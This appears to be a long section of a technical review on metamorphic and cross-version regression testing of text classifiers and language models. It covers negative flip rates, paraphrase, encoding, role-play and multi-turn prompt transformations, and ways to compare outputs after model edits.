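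### Alteron, a release check for text classifiers

*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) applies metamorphic relations across successive versions of text classifiers, which assign each text a label from a fixed list. The tool runs automatically when developers submit a new version and can stop its release.

Alteron first builds a fixed set of test pairs by applying rule-based transformations to labeled examples. It discards and logs pairs that fail automatic checks. It tests every later version on the same pairs, so a difference in the results cannot come from different test data. For each version, the tool stores a snapshot of the predicted labels, the confidence scores and which pairs satisfy the relation. The snapshot of the last accepted version serves as the baseline, so the old model does not have to run again.

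When a new version arrives, Alteron compares the two snapshots only on the source examples that both versions classify correctly. On this matched subset, let P_f and P_g be the shares of pairs on which the old and new versions satisfy the relation. The tool calculates

Δ = P_g − P_f

for each relation and flags a regression if Δ falls below a threshold that the developer can set. Each relation also has a severity category. A flag on a serious one makes the check fail and blocks the release, while a flag on a less serious one may only produce a warning.

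Hossain and colleagues implemented ten relations, drawing on Cho and colleagues' catalog of 191. Four apply to sentiment analysis, including inserting a negation and changing a period to an exclamation mark. Three apply to natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and include swapping gendered words. The other three are general. They add extra spaces, change capitalization or introduce keyboard typos, none of which should change any label.

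They tested four versions of a classifier from BERT, a family of relatively small language models. The second was a retrained copy of the first, the third was distilled (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one), and the fourth stored its numbers at 8-bit precision to save memory. Across nine combinations of dataset and relation family, the tool made 81 comparisons and flagged 16 regressions, 11 of which blocked a release. All 16 involved the general relations. Distillation produced the most flags, and reducing the precision produced only one.

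The most striking case was retraining on MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset. Accuracy on the original examples rose from 0.46 to 0.73, but the pass rate for inserted spaces fell from 0.69 to 0.45 on 7,513 matched examples, a drop that accuracy alone would not have shown.

Repaired examples offset broken ones in the change in pass rate, Δ. Let b be the number of matched examples on which the old version satisfied the relation and the new one does not, r the number on which the reverse is true, and n the size of the subset. Then Δ = (r − b)/n. In the MultiNLI case, the net loss was about 1,840 examples, but the number of newly broken ones could have been anywhere from about 1,840 to about 4,160. A report on a model edit should give b and r separately, because both count changes that the edit was not supposed to make.

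The matched subset is well justified because it guarantees that f(x) = g(x), so a new violation of an invariance relation must come from a changed answer to the transformed text. But it also removes every example that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, where consistent side effects would appear. Alteron reports the change in accuracy on the source examples separately, but gains can cancel losses there too. The subset also leaves out everything the old version got wrong, which alone excluded more than half of the examples in the MultiNLI case.

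Another limitation is that Alteron uses a fixed threshold, which does not account for sample size as a significance test would. The reported drops suggest that the threshold lay between about 5 and 7 percentage points. A drop of 24 points on 7,513 examples is clearly not chance, but Alteron also has a fast mode that samples only a few examples per relation, where a drop above the threshold could be due to chance.

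It is also unclear how well the results carry over to edits of large language models. The classifiers choose from a few labels, so comparing their outputs is trivial. None of the three updates had a narrow target, so the study did not test whether the method can separate intended changes from side effects. A version for model edits could use the old model's answers in place of the labels and keep every out-of-scope prompt, including those the old model answered wrongly.

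### How often updates break correct answers

Researchers who study model updates already count broken examples individually. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a study of image classifiers, calls an example a negative flip if the old model classified it correctly and the new one does not. A positive flip is the reverse. For N examples with correct labels yᵢ, the negative flip rate is

NFR = (1/N) · #{i : f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and g(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ},

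where # means "the number of". The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change.

In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) measured negative flips, which are examples the old model got right and the new model got wrong, on language tasks. They fine-tuned BERT and then replaced it with a larger or newer model. On the question-matching task QQP, moving to the larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.82% of all examples were negative flips.

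Even repeating the same training with a different random seed, which changes only its random choices, produced negative flip rates of 2.32% to 4.17% on four tasks. On one of these, the paraphrase task MRPC, average accuracy was 86.03% both before and after, so about as many answers broke as were repaired. A comparison between a fine-tuned model and a separately trained one is therefore likely to include some flips unrelated to the new training data. A direct weight edit avoids this problem because it starts from f itself.

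*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate. This gives the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make. Xie and colleagues' figures imply a share of about 48% for the larger BERT on MRPC.

Flips also occur in much larger models. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates above 60% in some language model updates, with more flips when the performance gain was small. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, "blue whale", but Qwen3 answered "howler monkey". The old models solved between 43 and 125 of the HumanEval programming problems analyzed, and each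 new model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

Sheng and Lu also looked for ways to predict flips without knowing the right answer. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, measuring how far the update had shifted the probabilities of the words in an answer helped more often. No measure was best everywhere, so a large shift in probabilities is a reason to inspect a prompt but does not show that its answer has become worse.

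These studies concern general updates, which are supposed to change many answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) comes closer to a targeted intervention. It adds one behavior, declining to answer unanswerable questions about images, and uses the negative flip rate to measure how many previously correct answers are lost. This measure misses some side effects because it ignores answers that change from one mistake to another.

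### Flips on transformed inputs

Most flip rates compare f(x) with g(x) because they come from untransformed benchmark questions. Xie and colleagues also compared f(Tx) with g(Tx), using CheckList, the test method from Ribeiro and colleagues' *Beyond Accuracy*. Xie and colleagues generated 500 cases for each of ten tests of paraphrase detection. In one test, replacing an adjective with a synonym should not have changed the label. The original BERT made no errors, but the larger BERT failed 42.3% of the cases. The same update had negative flip rates of 2.82% to 5.88% on four ordinary benchmarks.

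The synonym result depended heavily on the random seed, averaging 77.0% over five seeds with a standard deviation of 26.2 points. Xie and colleagues observed that a model tended to pass or fail almost all the cases in a test, probably because the cases came from the same few templates. The 500 cases are therefore much weaker evidence than 500 unrelated prompts would be. A negative flip rate of zero is also uninformative when the old model failed every case, as it did in a test of "before" and "after", because the new model had no correct answers to break.

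*CASPER* (2026) follows earlier work in judging regressions on slices, which are groups of related prompts on which a model should perform uniformly. It uses slices because single prompts are too erratic and an overall average is too coarse. A source prompt and its transformed versions could form such a slice.

The form of the prompt can affect the number of flips even when the task stays the same. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared two published prompts that ask a language model to judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. EXAM, which takes the model through a rubric in several steps, led to much higher regression rates than UMBRELA for nearly all model families. The suggested explanation is that a small shift in the weights can change one step of the rubric and, with it, the final judgment. If that is right, a locality test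 that uses only short, direct prompts may underestimate how much an edit affects longer tasks.

The clearest evidence that a model update can cause errors on transformed inputs but not on the originals comes from image classifiers. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) studied adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause a wrong label. They call an image a robustness negative flip if an attack fails to find such a change against the old model but finds one against the new model.

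In a comparison of seven published classifiers on 2,000 small color images, roughly 2% to 6% of the images were robustness negative flips even when the new model was more robust on average. Very few of these images were also ordinary negative flips, so the new model usually still classified the unaltered image correctly. The side effect therefore appeared only on Tx, and comparing f(x) with g(x) would not have revealed it. However, the attack searched for the most damaging change to each image separately for each model, so a fixed paraphrase or role-play framing is a much weaker test.

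Angioni and colleagues also tried training the new model to avoid flips. One method, taken from *Positive-Congruent Training*, penalizes the new model for departing from the old one on images the old one classified correctly. Averaged over ten updates, it reduced ordinary negative flips by 1.58 percentage points compared with replacing the old model without this penalty, but increased robustness negative flips by 11.05 points. In the worst case, ordinary flips fell from 3.27% to 1.12% while robustness flips rose from 5.25% to 40.35%.

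Some of that damage may have come from further training on unaltered images rather than from the penalty. When Angioni and colleagues applied the penalty to adversarial images instead, robustness flips still increased, but only by 2.16 points. Their own method preserves the old model's behavior on adversarial images that the old model classified correctly, and keeps the new model close to the more robust model it was trained from. It reduced ordinary flips by 1.00 point and robustness flips by 0.18. The usual locality penalty in model editing resembles the version that used unaltered images, since it keeps the edited model close to the original on a sample of ordinary text.

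## How the four transformations are built and what they preserve

Comparing two model versions can reveal side effects only on the prompts the tester runs, and four kinds of transformation can supply those prompts. A paraphrase rewords the question. An encoding presents the same question in another form, for example by adding typos, capitalizing it, translating it or putting it in a cipher. A role-play framing asks the model to answer as a character, and multi-turn wrapping places the question inside a longer conversation.

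None of the four transformations should change the fact the model outputs, the label it assigns, or whether it answers or refuses. They differ in what else may change and in the conditions required for the relation to hold.

| Transformation | The answer should stay the same if | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The new wording asks for exactly the same thing | Wording, and to some extent length |
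| Encoding | The model can decode the prompt | Language or script of the reply, remarks about the spelling |
| Role-play framing | The character would know the answer and give it sincerely | Tone, style and length |
| Multi-turn wrapping | The earlier turns do not alter what the question refers to | References to earlier turns, length |

Suppose the edited model answers "English" to the plain Darrieux prompt and, as a quiz-show host, announces with some patter that the correct answer is English. A relation that compared the full replies would report a violation. The tester therefore needs a function e that reduces a reply to the part that matters, such as the language it names or whether it refuses. The invariance relation then becomes

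e(g(x)) = e(g(Tx)).

This relation is weaker than a comparison of full replies. It gives fewer false alarms, but it misses any change in what e discards, including a change of tone that the intervention caused.

### Where testers have used metamorphic relations

Zheng and colleagues surveyed 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models, found in a search that ran to the end of April 2026. Seventy test language models or systems built on them, 34 use language models to automate metamorphic testing, and some do both. Most of this work concerns single prompts, and the tests check for factual errors, social bias, unstable answers, faulty code, and failures in dialogue systems and agents.

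Most of the studies they describe also test one model at a time. MetaCompress is an exception that compares a compressed code model with the larger model it was trained to imitate. The two could have similar accuracy, but the compressed model's performance fell by up to 285% more under adversarial attacks.

Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023) applied *METAL*, an early framework for such tests, to PaLM, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. It has 13 transformations, from swapping characters to replacing whole sentences, and templates that combine them with an output relation. The relation requires equal labels in classification tasks and a distance between the two replies below a threshold in tasks with free-text answers.

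The three models are long out of date, but the study's findings about bad transformations still apply. Hyun and colleagues also asked language models to write some of the transformed texts. One model turned a question about things that are bad for the body into a nearly meaningless one about a dead body. Another text, about someone leaving an airline, came out as unreadable strings of letters. Models often fail on unreadable text, so a transformation that produces it will look very good at finding faults.

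To fix this, they multiplied each relation's failure rate by a score for the quality of its transformed texts. A relation with a failure rate of 0.6 and a quality of 0.3 scores 0.18, while one with a failure rate of 0.3 and a quality of 0.9 scores 0.27. The quality score measures how similar the original and transformed texts are in meaning, adjusted for the number of sentences. It drops to zero if the similarity reaches 0.98, because the transformation presumably changed nothing. A very good paraphrase could also reach 0.98, so the score suits typos better than paraphrases.

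Zheng and colleagues cite evidence of the same problem in code. A study of tools that detect defects in programs found that many publicly shared transformations inadvertently changed what the code does.

### A catalog of 191 relations

The largest collection of relations for language tasks comes from Cho and colleagues. They screened 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated explicit relations, and extracted 191 distinct ones for 24 tasks. The most common output relation is equivalence, followed by difference. Sentiment analysis has the most relations, 32, but 20 of them come from a single paper.

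They implemented 36 relations and ran them on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two entities in a text. For each task they drew 1,000 inputs from a standard dataset. Ordinary code made the simple changes, such as adding spaces, and a language model, Hermes 2, made the complex ones, such as paraphrases. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 itself.

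Across 561,267 tests, the mean violation rate was 18%. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, 21%. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The differences between transformations are more likely to hold for newer models.

| Change to the text | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Capitalization | 10% |
| Digits and symbols in place of letters ("leet") | 11% |
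| Extra spaces | 12% |
| Translation into another language and back | 16% |
| Paraphrase | 17% |
| Swapped characters | 18% |
| Keyboard typos | 21% |
| Random replacement characters | 23% |

In the first row, which serves as a control, the tool ran identical text twice and 10% of the tests still failed. Capitalization therefore added no visible failures, and paraphrase added perhaps 7 percentage points. These differences are approximate because most transformations ran several times on inputs with two parts, which gives some tasks more weight. Even so, without the control, a tester would blame paraphrasing for violations that also occur when the text is unchanged.

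Failure rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The relation with the lowest rate applies when a premise implies two other sentences, and it requires that the model not label those two sentences as contradictory. Two of the three possible labels satisfy this relation, so it is hard to violate. The relation with the highest rate applies to pairs of entities whose connection runs one way, such as parent and child. If the tester swaps the two, the model must name the opposite connection. Cho and colleagues list this relation among those that combine a high failure rate with few false alarms.

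They also compared the verdicts with the correct labels for the source inputs.

| | Relation held | Relation violated |
|---|---|---|
| Source answer correct | About 53% | About 11% |
| Source answer wrong | About 27% | About 10% |

In 27% of the tests, the model was wrong about the source text but the relation still held, often because the model made a similar mistake on the follow-up. These shares imply that the relations flagged only about 10 of every 37 wrong source answers. The true proportion may be somewhat higher, since some answers that did not match the label were acceptable. The relations also caught problems in 11% of the tests where the source answer was right, which a labeled test would have missed.

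### How many violations were real

Cho and colleagues drew three violations at random from each combination of model, task and relation, inspected them by hand, and judged 62% to be real faults. (The paper gives the number inspected as 937 in one place and 967 in another.) Because a relation with thousands of violations counted no more than one with a handful, 62% is not an estimate for the whole set of violations.

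Bad transformations were the most common cause of false alarms. Some changed the prompt too little when the relation required a different answer, and others changed it too much, as when a misspelling tool turned "capital" into "apitpul". Most of the other false alarms came from comparing free-text answers.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes the tool behind the experiments. Each relation in the tool has a function that transforms the input and a function that compares the outputs. It can also have restrictions on the inputs and outputs, and the tool marks groups that break them as invalid. The paper reports false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

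A transformation can be as slight as adding spaces. In one example from the paper, a passage states that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asks which features glaciers form. GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown", but it answered "cirque" after the tool added some spaces.

By default, the model under test also writes the complex transformations, which would cause trouble in tests of a model edit. If the edit has damaged the model's language ability, the edited model will write worse paraphrases, and a tester will not know whether a failure comes from the answers or the questions. A separate model should write the follow-up prompts once, and the original and edited models should both answer that same set.

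The catalog's transformations leave the task instruction fixed. Its results therefore support metamorphic relations for paraphrased or misspelled text, but they give no reason to expect the same answer after a role-play framing or several turns of conversation.

### Paraphrase

A tester can write paraphrases by hand, use templates or ask a language model for them. A model is the easiest source of varied wording, but the tester must then check that each paraphrase has the same meaning as the original question.

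Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used a sequence of checks that would suit edited facts well:

1. GPT-4.1-mini generates several paraphrases, with cues that vary the structure or the tone.
2. A filter removes any that share 80% or more of their words with the original, counted against the shorter of the two.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether each remaining paraphrase asks for exactly the same information.
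4. A second model, trained to decide whether one text follows from another, checks that the original and the paraphrase imply each other.

People then compared about 1,250 pairs and judged that the two questions meant the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. The fourth check runs in both directions, so it should reject the doubtful CounterFact prompt about the language people speak where Danielle Darrieux is from, because her mother tongue does not follow from where she comes from.

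They tested 13 models without modifying them and turned off random sampling during generation. GPT-4.1's average obscures large differences among its results.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions with conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
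| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

A question has conflicting verdicts if, for example, the model answers it correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. On SimpleQA, average accuracy barely changed, yet nearly a third of the questions had conflicting verdicts. Across all models, the share reached 47.6%. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but neither group was fully consistent.

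The share depends on the number of paraphrases, because each extra wording is another chance for a conflict, so studies that use different numbers of paraphrases are hard to compare. With conflicts this common, a paraphrase test of a model edit will probably find many inherited violations.

In other recent studies, the effect of paraphrasing varied with the task. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing multiple-choice science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 points. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), paraphrasing did not reliably shift four models' average choices in dilemmas such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolor from the rain first. Individual answers could still have flipped in both directions without changing the average.

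Its rule for accepting paraphrases is worth copying. Two judges assessed each one, and an objection from either excluded it. Nobody repaired rejected paraphrases or looked at the tested models' answers when selecting prompts. After selection, 262 prompts remained. Testers who drop paraphrases only after seeing a surprising answer may discard the cases that reveal the faults they are looking for.

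Automatic similarity scores are a weaker safeguard. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) paraphrases the instructions given to models that grade other models' answers. The versions had an average similarity of 0.93 on a common measure, well above the usual threshold of 0.80. Human annotators were less sure that the versions set the same task, and gave them an average of 76 out of 100. The models' grades agreed poorly across versions, and some of that disagreement may reflect real differences between the instructions.

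The choice of paraphraser could also affect the result. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) repeated its analysis with paraphrases from Claude, Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-5 and found the same effect with each. It also found that on multiple-choice tests, paraphrasing only the correct option and counting the best-scoring version raised scores by 5 to 9 points, so the tester has to treat every option alike.

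Much of the difference between replies to paraphrases of an open-ended prompt would occur even without the paraphrasing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 20 replies to each of 150 prompts from 42 models. Replies to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 for replies to different paraphrases. For such prompts, a relation can reasonably require replies to make the same main claim, but not to have the same text.

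### Typos, letter case, translation and ciphers

Encodings range from swapping two letters to applying a cipher that makes the text unreadable at a glance. Code can apply most encodings exactly, so the tester knows what changed. If the encoding is reversible, such as a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, code can also decode the follow-up prompt and confirm that it matches the source. Random typos can't be checked this way. They can also turn one word into another, so the tester should keep them out of names and numbers. A misspelled "Darrieux" might refer to someone else or to nobody.

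Changing letter case keeps the facts in a text but can change its tone. In Cho and colleagues' catalog, capitalizing nouns and adjectives should make a sentiment rating stronger (a directional relation), while capitalizing a question should leave the answer unchanged (an invariance relation).

When a prompt is translated, the tester has to compare answers across languages. If the tester asks in French for Darrieux's mother tongue, "anglais" satisfies the edit and "français" does not. Translating the prompt back and comparing it with the original catches gross errors, but a mistake in one direction may cancel out in the other, so a bilingual reader is the safer check. Zheng and colleagues describe a validation of one testing framework in which the quality of the transformations and the output comparisons varied substantially between languages.

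Typos still make recent models less accurate. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard noise lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 points in thinking mode. This drop was 1.6 times the drop with reasoning switched off, although the two modes were almost equally accurate on clean text. Swapped letters lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 13 points on school mathematics but by almost nothing on yes-or-no questions. Inserting filler text had little effect on any of the models.

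*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) also found larger losses on reasoning than on classification. In *LANTERN* (2026), however, the effect of noise depended on both the model and the dataset, and some models scored higher on noisy text than on clean text.

A transformation that looks destructive to a person may hardly affect a model. Japanese writers often type a word by its sound and then choose the wrong characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) imitated this by replacing words with others that sound alike but have different meanings. Average accuracy fell by only 0.004, from 0.609. The models probably inferred the intended word from the rest of the sentence. A judge who compared the original and altered prompts literally would have rejected the altered ones, although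 they still worked as versions of the same question.

### Separating the edit from the ability to decode

To answer an encoded question, a model has to decode the prompt and then produce the answer. If it fails, you may not be able to tell from the reply alone which step went wrong. Suppose a tester encodes 100 in-scope prompts about edited facts, and the original model f can decode only 60 of them. If the edited model g gives the new answer to 54 prompts, all among those 60, the edit reached 90% of the prompts that tested it. Counting all 100 prompts would give 54%.

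The tester can fix this by keeping only the prompts that f can decode. To find them, the tester can ask f to write out the plain text, or check whether f gives its old answer to the encoded prompt. A transcription is direct evidence of decoding, but a model that can transcribe a cipher on request may not decode it while answering a question. The old answer shows that f decoded the prompt while answering, unless it could have guessed the answer. "French" is an easy guess for the mother tongue of someone with a French name, so using both checks is safer.

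For the Darrieux edit, the possible outcomes on an encoded prompt are as follows.

| Original model f | Edited model g | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot decode the prompt | Any reply | No evidence about the edit's reach |
| Decodes it and answers "French" | Answers "English" | The edit carries over to the encoded form |
| Decodes it and answers "French" | Answers "French" | The edit does not reach the encoded form |
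| Decodes it and answers "French" | Cannot decode the prompt | The edit may have damaged decoding |

The last row is why the tester must not filter on g. If the edit made the model worse at reading ciphers, keeping only the prompts that g can decode would hide that side effect. The tester can confirm the damage by giving both models encoded prompts on unrelated subjects. Filtering on f leaves the easier prompts, so the result applies only to them.

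A model that cannot decode a prompt may reply that it does not understand or cannot help, and a simple classifier could count that reply as a refusal. An unlearned model would then appear to withhold the information when it had only failed to decode the question. The result is valid only if the original model, before unlearning, decoded the same prompt and gave the information. Even then, the tester should check that the unlearned model can still decode it.

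The filter matters less for out-of-scope prompts. If neither model can read the prompt and both say so, the cross-version check correctly passes, but the test provides no information about the Rocard fact.

### Role-play framing

A tester can build a role-play prompt from a template that describes a character and a situation and has a slot for the source question. The question can keep its exact wording, which removes one source of error, but the tester still needs to check the character and situation added around it.

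A frame can change the right answer. Darrieux was born in 1917, so a character from the 18th century should not know of her. A false answer may be appropriate for a character who lies, jokes or lives in an invented world. In these cases, "the character would say English" and "her mother tongue is English" are different claims, and only the second is about the edited fact. A suitable frame uses a character who would know the answer and has a reason to state it plainly, such as the quiz-show host. Judges can screen the frames on those two points before anyone runs the models.

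The catalog of Cho and colleagues includes relations for dialogue systems with a persona, such as replacing a sentence in the persona with a synonymous one. These keep the persona and vary its wording, so they do not specify what should happen when the tester adds a persona to a plain question. The closest entries add background about an industrial sector or an instruction about security to a multiple-choice question, and the model's choice should stay the same.

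Zheng and colleagues warn against relations that are too strong or too weak. For role-play, requiring identical text is too strong, while requiring only that both replies mention a language is too weak, since one could say "French" and the other "English". The useful relation requires the same stated fact, or the same decision to refuse, but lets style and length vary.

Hyun and colleagues tested something similar to a role-play framing by adding a sentence that said a person of a certain gender, age, race or orientation had asked the question, with 21 options. This gives an identity to the user rather than the model. *Position* (2026) includes irrelevant details about users among the changes that should not affect the output. On question answering, about 90% of the tests failed. But most of these answers were free text and the threshold was on overall similarity, so we can't tell from this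 figure how often the stated fact changed. The three models had lower failure rates when the output was a label.

Two additions would make the same experiment more informative about an edit. The first is a neutral frame of the same length with no character in it, to show whether the role itself makes the difference. The small effect of filler text in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* suggests that length alone often does not. The second is a set of ordinary questions that f answers correctly without the frame, asked again inside it. If the frame changes many of those answers, it is a poor basis for an invariance relation, and only the cross-version check remains useful.

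For refusals, a role-play framing tests whether the model's decision depends on how the user presents the request. Hyun and colleagues cite earlier studies in which assigning roles to models led them to leak private information, so an unedited model can already violate this relation. The tester has to confirm that both prompts are requests for the same information, because a model may properly refuse to give information about a forbidden subject but agree to write a story that mentions the subject without revealing anything about it.

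### Multi-turn wrapping

The simplest wrapper places unrelated turns before the question. Another splits the question across turns, so that one turn introduces Danielle Darrieux and a later one asks for "her" mother tongue. The answer should stay the same as long as "her" still refers to Darrieux, but it may change if the user mentions another actress in between.

In *MORTAR*, Guo, Aleti and colleagues (2024) automated a check for this. They started from 500 conversations about short texts, containing 7,983 questions, and shuffled, removed or repeated questions, alone and in combination. Each change can alter the meaning of some later questions but not others, so the tool has to choose a relation for each question.

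To check whether the original and changed conversations are equivalent, the tool has a language model rewrite the question for each one so that it makes sense on its own. "How old is he?" might become "How old is Alex?" for the original and "How old is Bob?" for the changed one. A model then answers both questions, and the tool averages the similarity of the questions with the similarity of the answers. If the average is at least 0.8, the tool treats the contexts as equivalent, and the answer should stay the same. Otherwise the answer should change.

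The averaging can go wrong when two different questions have the same answer. If Alex and Bob are both 30, identical answers raise the score. Requiring a different answer has a similar weakness, because changing Alex to Bob may not change the age. For an edit, the first relation is safer, because the answer should still be "English" if the context still identifies Darrieux.

Guo and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5. GPT-5 answered 5.8% of the questions wrongly in the original conversations and violated 20.7% of the relations in the changed ones. About 84% of those violations involved questions it had answered correctly before. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, violated 52.6% of the relations.

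They also judged 120 violations by hand for each of three methods. With their own method, 75.8% of the violations were real. With transformations taken from METAL, such as typos and synonyms, applied to single questions in the same conversations, 60.8% were real, close to the 62% that Cho and colleagues found on other tasks. Their method may do better partly because rearranging whole questions leaves every sentence readable.

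Models can perform much worse when a request is spread over several turns than when they receive it all at once. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found an average performance drop of 39% across 15 models and six generation tasks. The models often made assumptions early, attempted a full solution too soon and then relied on it. Most of the drop came from lower reliability, with a smaller decline in the models' best performance. A tester who splits the edited question this way should therefore expect many inherited violations and may need more runs to see a difference between f and g.

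Conversations also complicate the comparison between versions. In a live conversation, each model's context includes its own earlier replies, so f and g may have different contexts at the final question. A changed final answer could come from the edit's effect on that question or from an earlier reply that changed the course of the conversation. The tester can remove this ambiguity by giving both models the same scripted history, including the assistant's turns, so that the final prompts are identical, as the cross-version check requires. But a script may contain replies that neither model would generate, and only a live run can show how a small change in an early turn grows over the conversation, so the two designs detect different side effects.

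## Deciding whether an output has changed

Every check on the four outputs compares two replies. The tester needs a rule for when two replies count as the same, and needs to know how often replies would count as different under that rule even if the model had not been edited.

### Ways to compare two replies

Exact comparison works well when the model chooses from a fixed list of labels. Cho and colleagues inspected violations by hand and found that comparing outputs caused no false alarms in natural language inference, where only three answers are possible. With free text, exact comparison flags answers that differ only in wording, such as "French" and "She grew up speaking French".

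For free text, they used a small language model to convert each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how close the replies are in meaning. They started with a threshold of 0.6, then examined preliminary results by hand and settled on 0.8 for similarity and 0.4 for dissimilarity. These thresholds reduced false alarms but kept only 75% of the real faults in the preliminary data.

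The score still produced false alarms. In question answering, 31% of them arose because the score counted "unknown" and a similar reply as different when they meant the same thing. In relation extraction, 24% arose because more than one answer was correct. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so either answer was right.

Similarity scores can also miss a real change. "Her mother tongue is French" and "Her mother tongue is English" share almost every word, so their embeddings may be close together, even though the test is about the one word that differs. This is another reason to compare only the extracted answers.

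Another option is to ask a language model whether two replies agree. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 nano to compare a model's replies with the answers in a dataset in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*. Unlike exact matching, a judge model can accept "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". But it also makes mistakes, and the earlier results on paraphrased grading instructions suggest that its verdicts depend on how its instructions are worded. A tester can measure its error rate on pairs of replies already known to agree or disagree, and should not tell it which reply came from the edited model.

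Reply length can distort the results of any of these methods. In *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on another model's answers picked up that model's wordy style, and the share of replies cut off by a fixed length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. As a result, the training that had helped most looked the most destructive. Role-play and multi-turn prompts also tend to produce long replies, so a tester should record how many replies were cut off.

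The tester must also decide which changes to count. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counts "flips" in both directions between right and wrong. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts only negative flips, from right to wrong. The negative flip rate on facts close to the edit that should have stayed the same averaged about 65% across five editing methods on GPT-J. Both measures would miss an edit that changed the model's answer for Michel Rocard's native language from "Italian" to "English", because both answers are wrong.

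### Distances between next-token distributions

Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A tester with access to these probabilities can detect a shift that has not yet changed the reply. Let p(v) and q(v) be the probabilities that the original model f and the edited model g assign to token v. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(f‖g) = Σᵥ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v)).

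It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences,

TV = ½ · Σᵥ |p(v) − q(v)|,

and lies between 0 and 1. Top-k overlap ignores the exact probabilities. If S_k(f) and S_k(g) are the sets of the k most probable tokens under each model, then

overlap = |S_k(f) ∩ S_k(g)| / k.

Two invented cases with a three-word vocabulary show how these measures differ from a comparison of answers.

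| | French | Italian | English | KL | TV | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | | French |
| Case 1, after | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.10 | French |
| Case 2, before | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.19 | | | French |
| Case 2, after | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | Italian |

In case 1, the probability of "English" has doubled but the answer is the same. In case 2, the probabilities have barely changed, but the answer is different because the top two options were nearly tied. It makes sense to report both the distance, which measures how much the edit changed the model's probabilities on that prompt, and the answer, which is what the user sees.

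*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies. The share of positions where the most probable token changed was about equal to the average total variation between the original and copied models' output distributions, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL divergence was harder to interpret because the same value implied different numbers of changed tokens for different models and texts. When two copies came from different models and texts and their rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%, KL ranked them in the wrong order in 11% of cases and total variation in 1%. The perturbations included rounding weights, removing layers and adding random noise, but no targeted edits, so the ratio may not hold for those.

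### What locality scores measure

Liu and colleagues focus on the standard locality test, which often compares the edited model's answers with a dataset's instead of the original model's. They argue that this is unreliable because the original model may never have given the dataset's answer, or may phrase it differently, and because some scores reward fluency. After "Massachusetts", for example, a model may predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

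An unedited Llama 3 8B answered 2,000 locality queries from zsRE, and a judge found that only about 33% of its replies agreed with the dataset. Even on the queries where they agreed, the model scored only 0.5% on exact match.

A more lenient scoring method feeds the model the dataset's answer one token at a time and counts how often it predicts the next token correctly. The model scored 40.6% on the queries where its answer matched the dataset's and 37.6% on those where it did not. Because this method barely separates the facts the model can recall from those it can't, it is unlikely to reveal whether an edit has damaged that recall.

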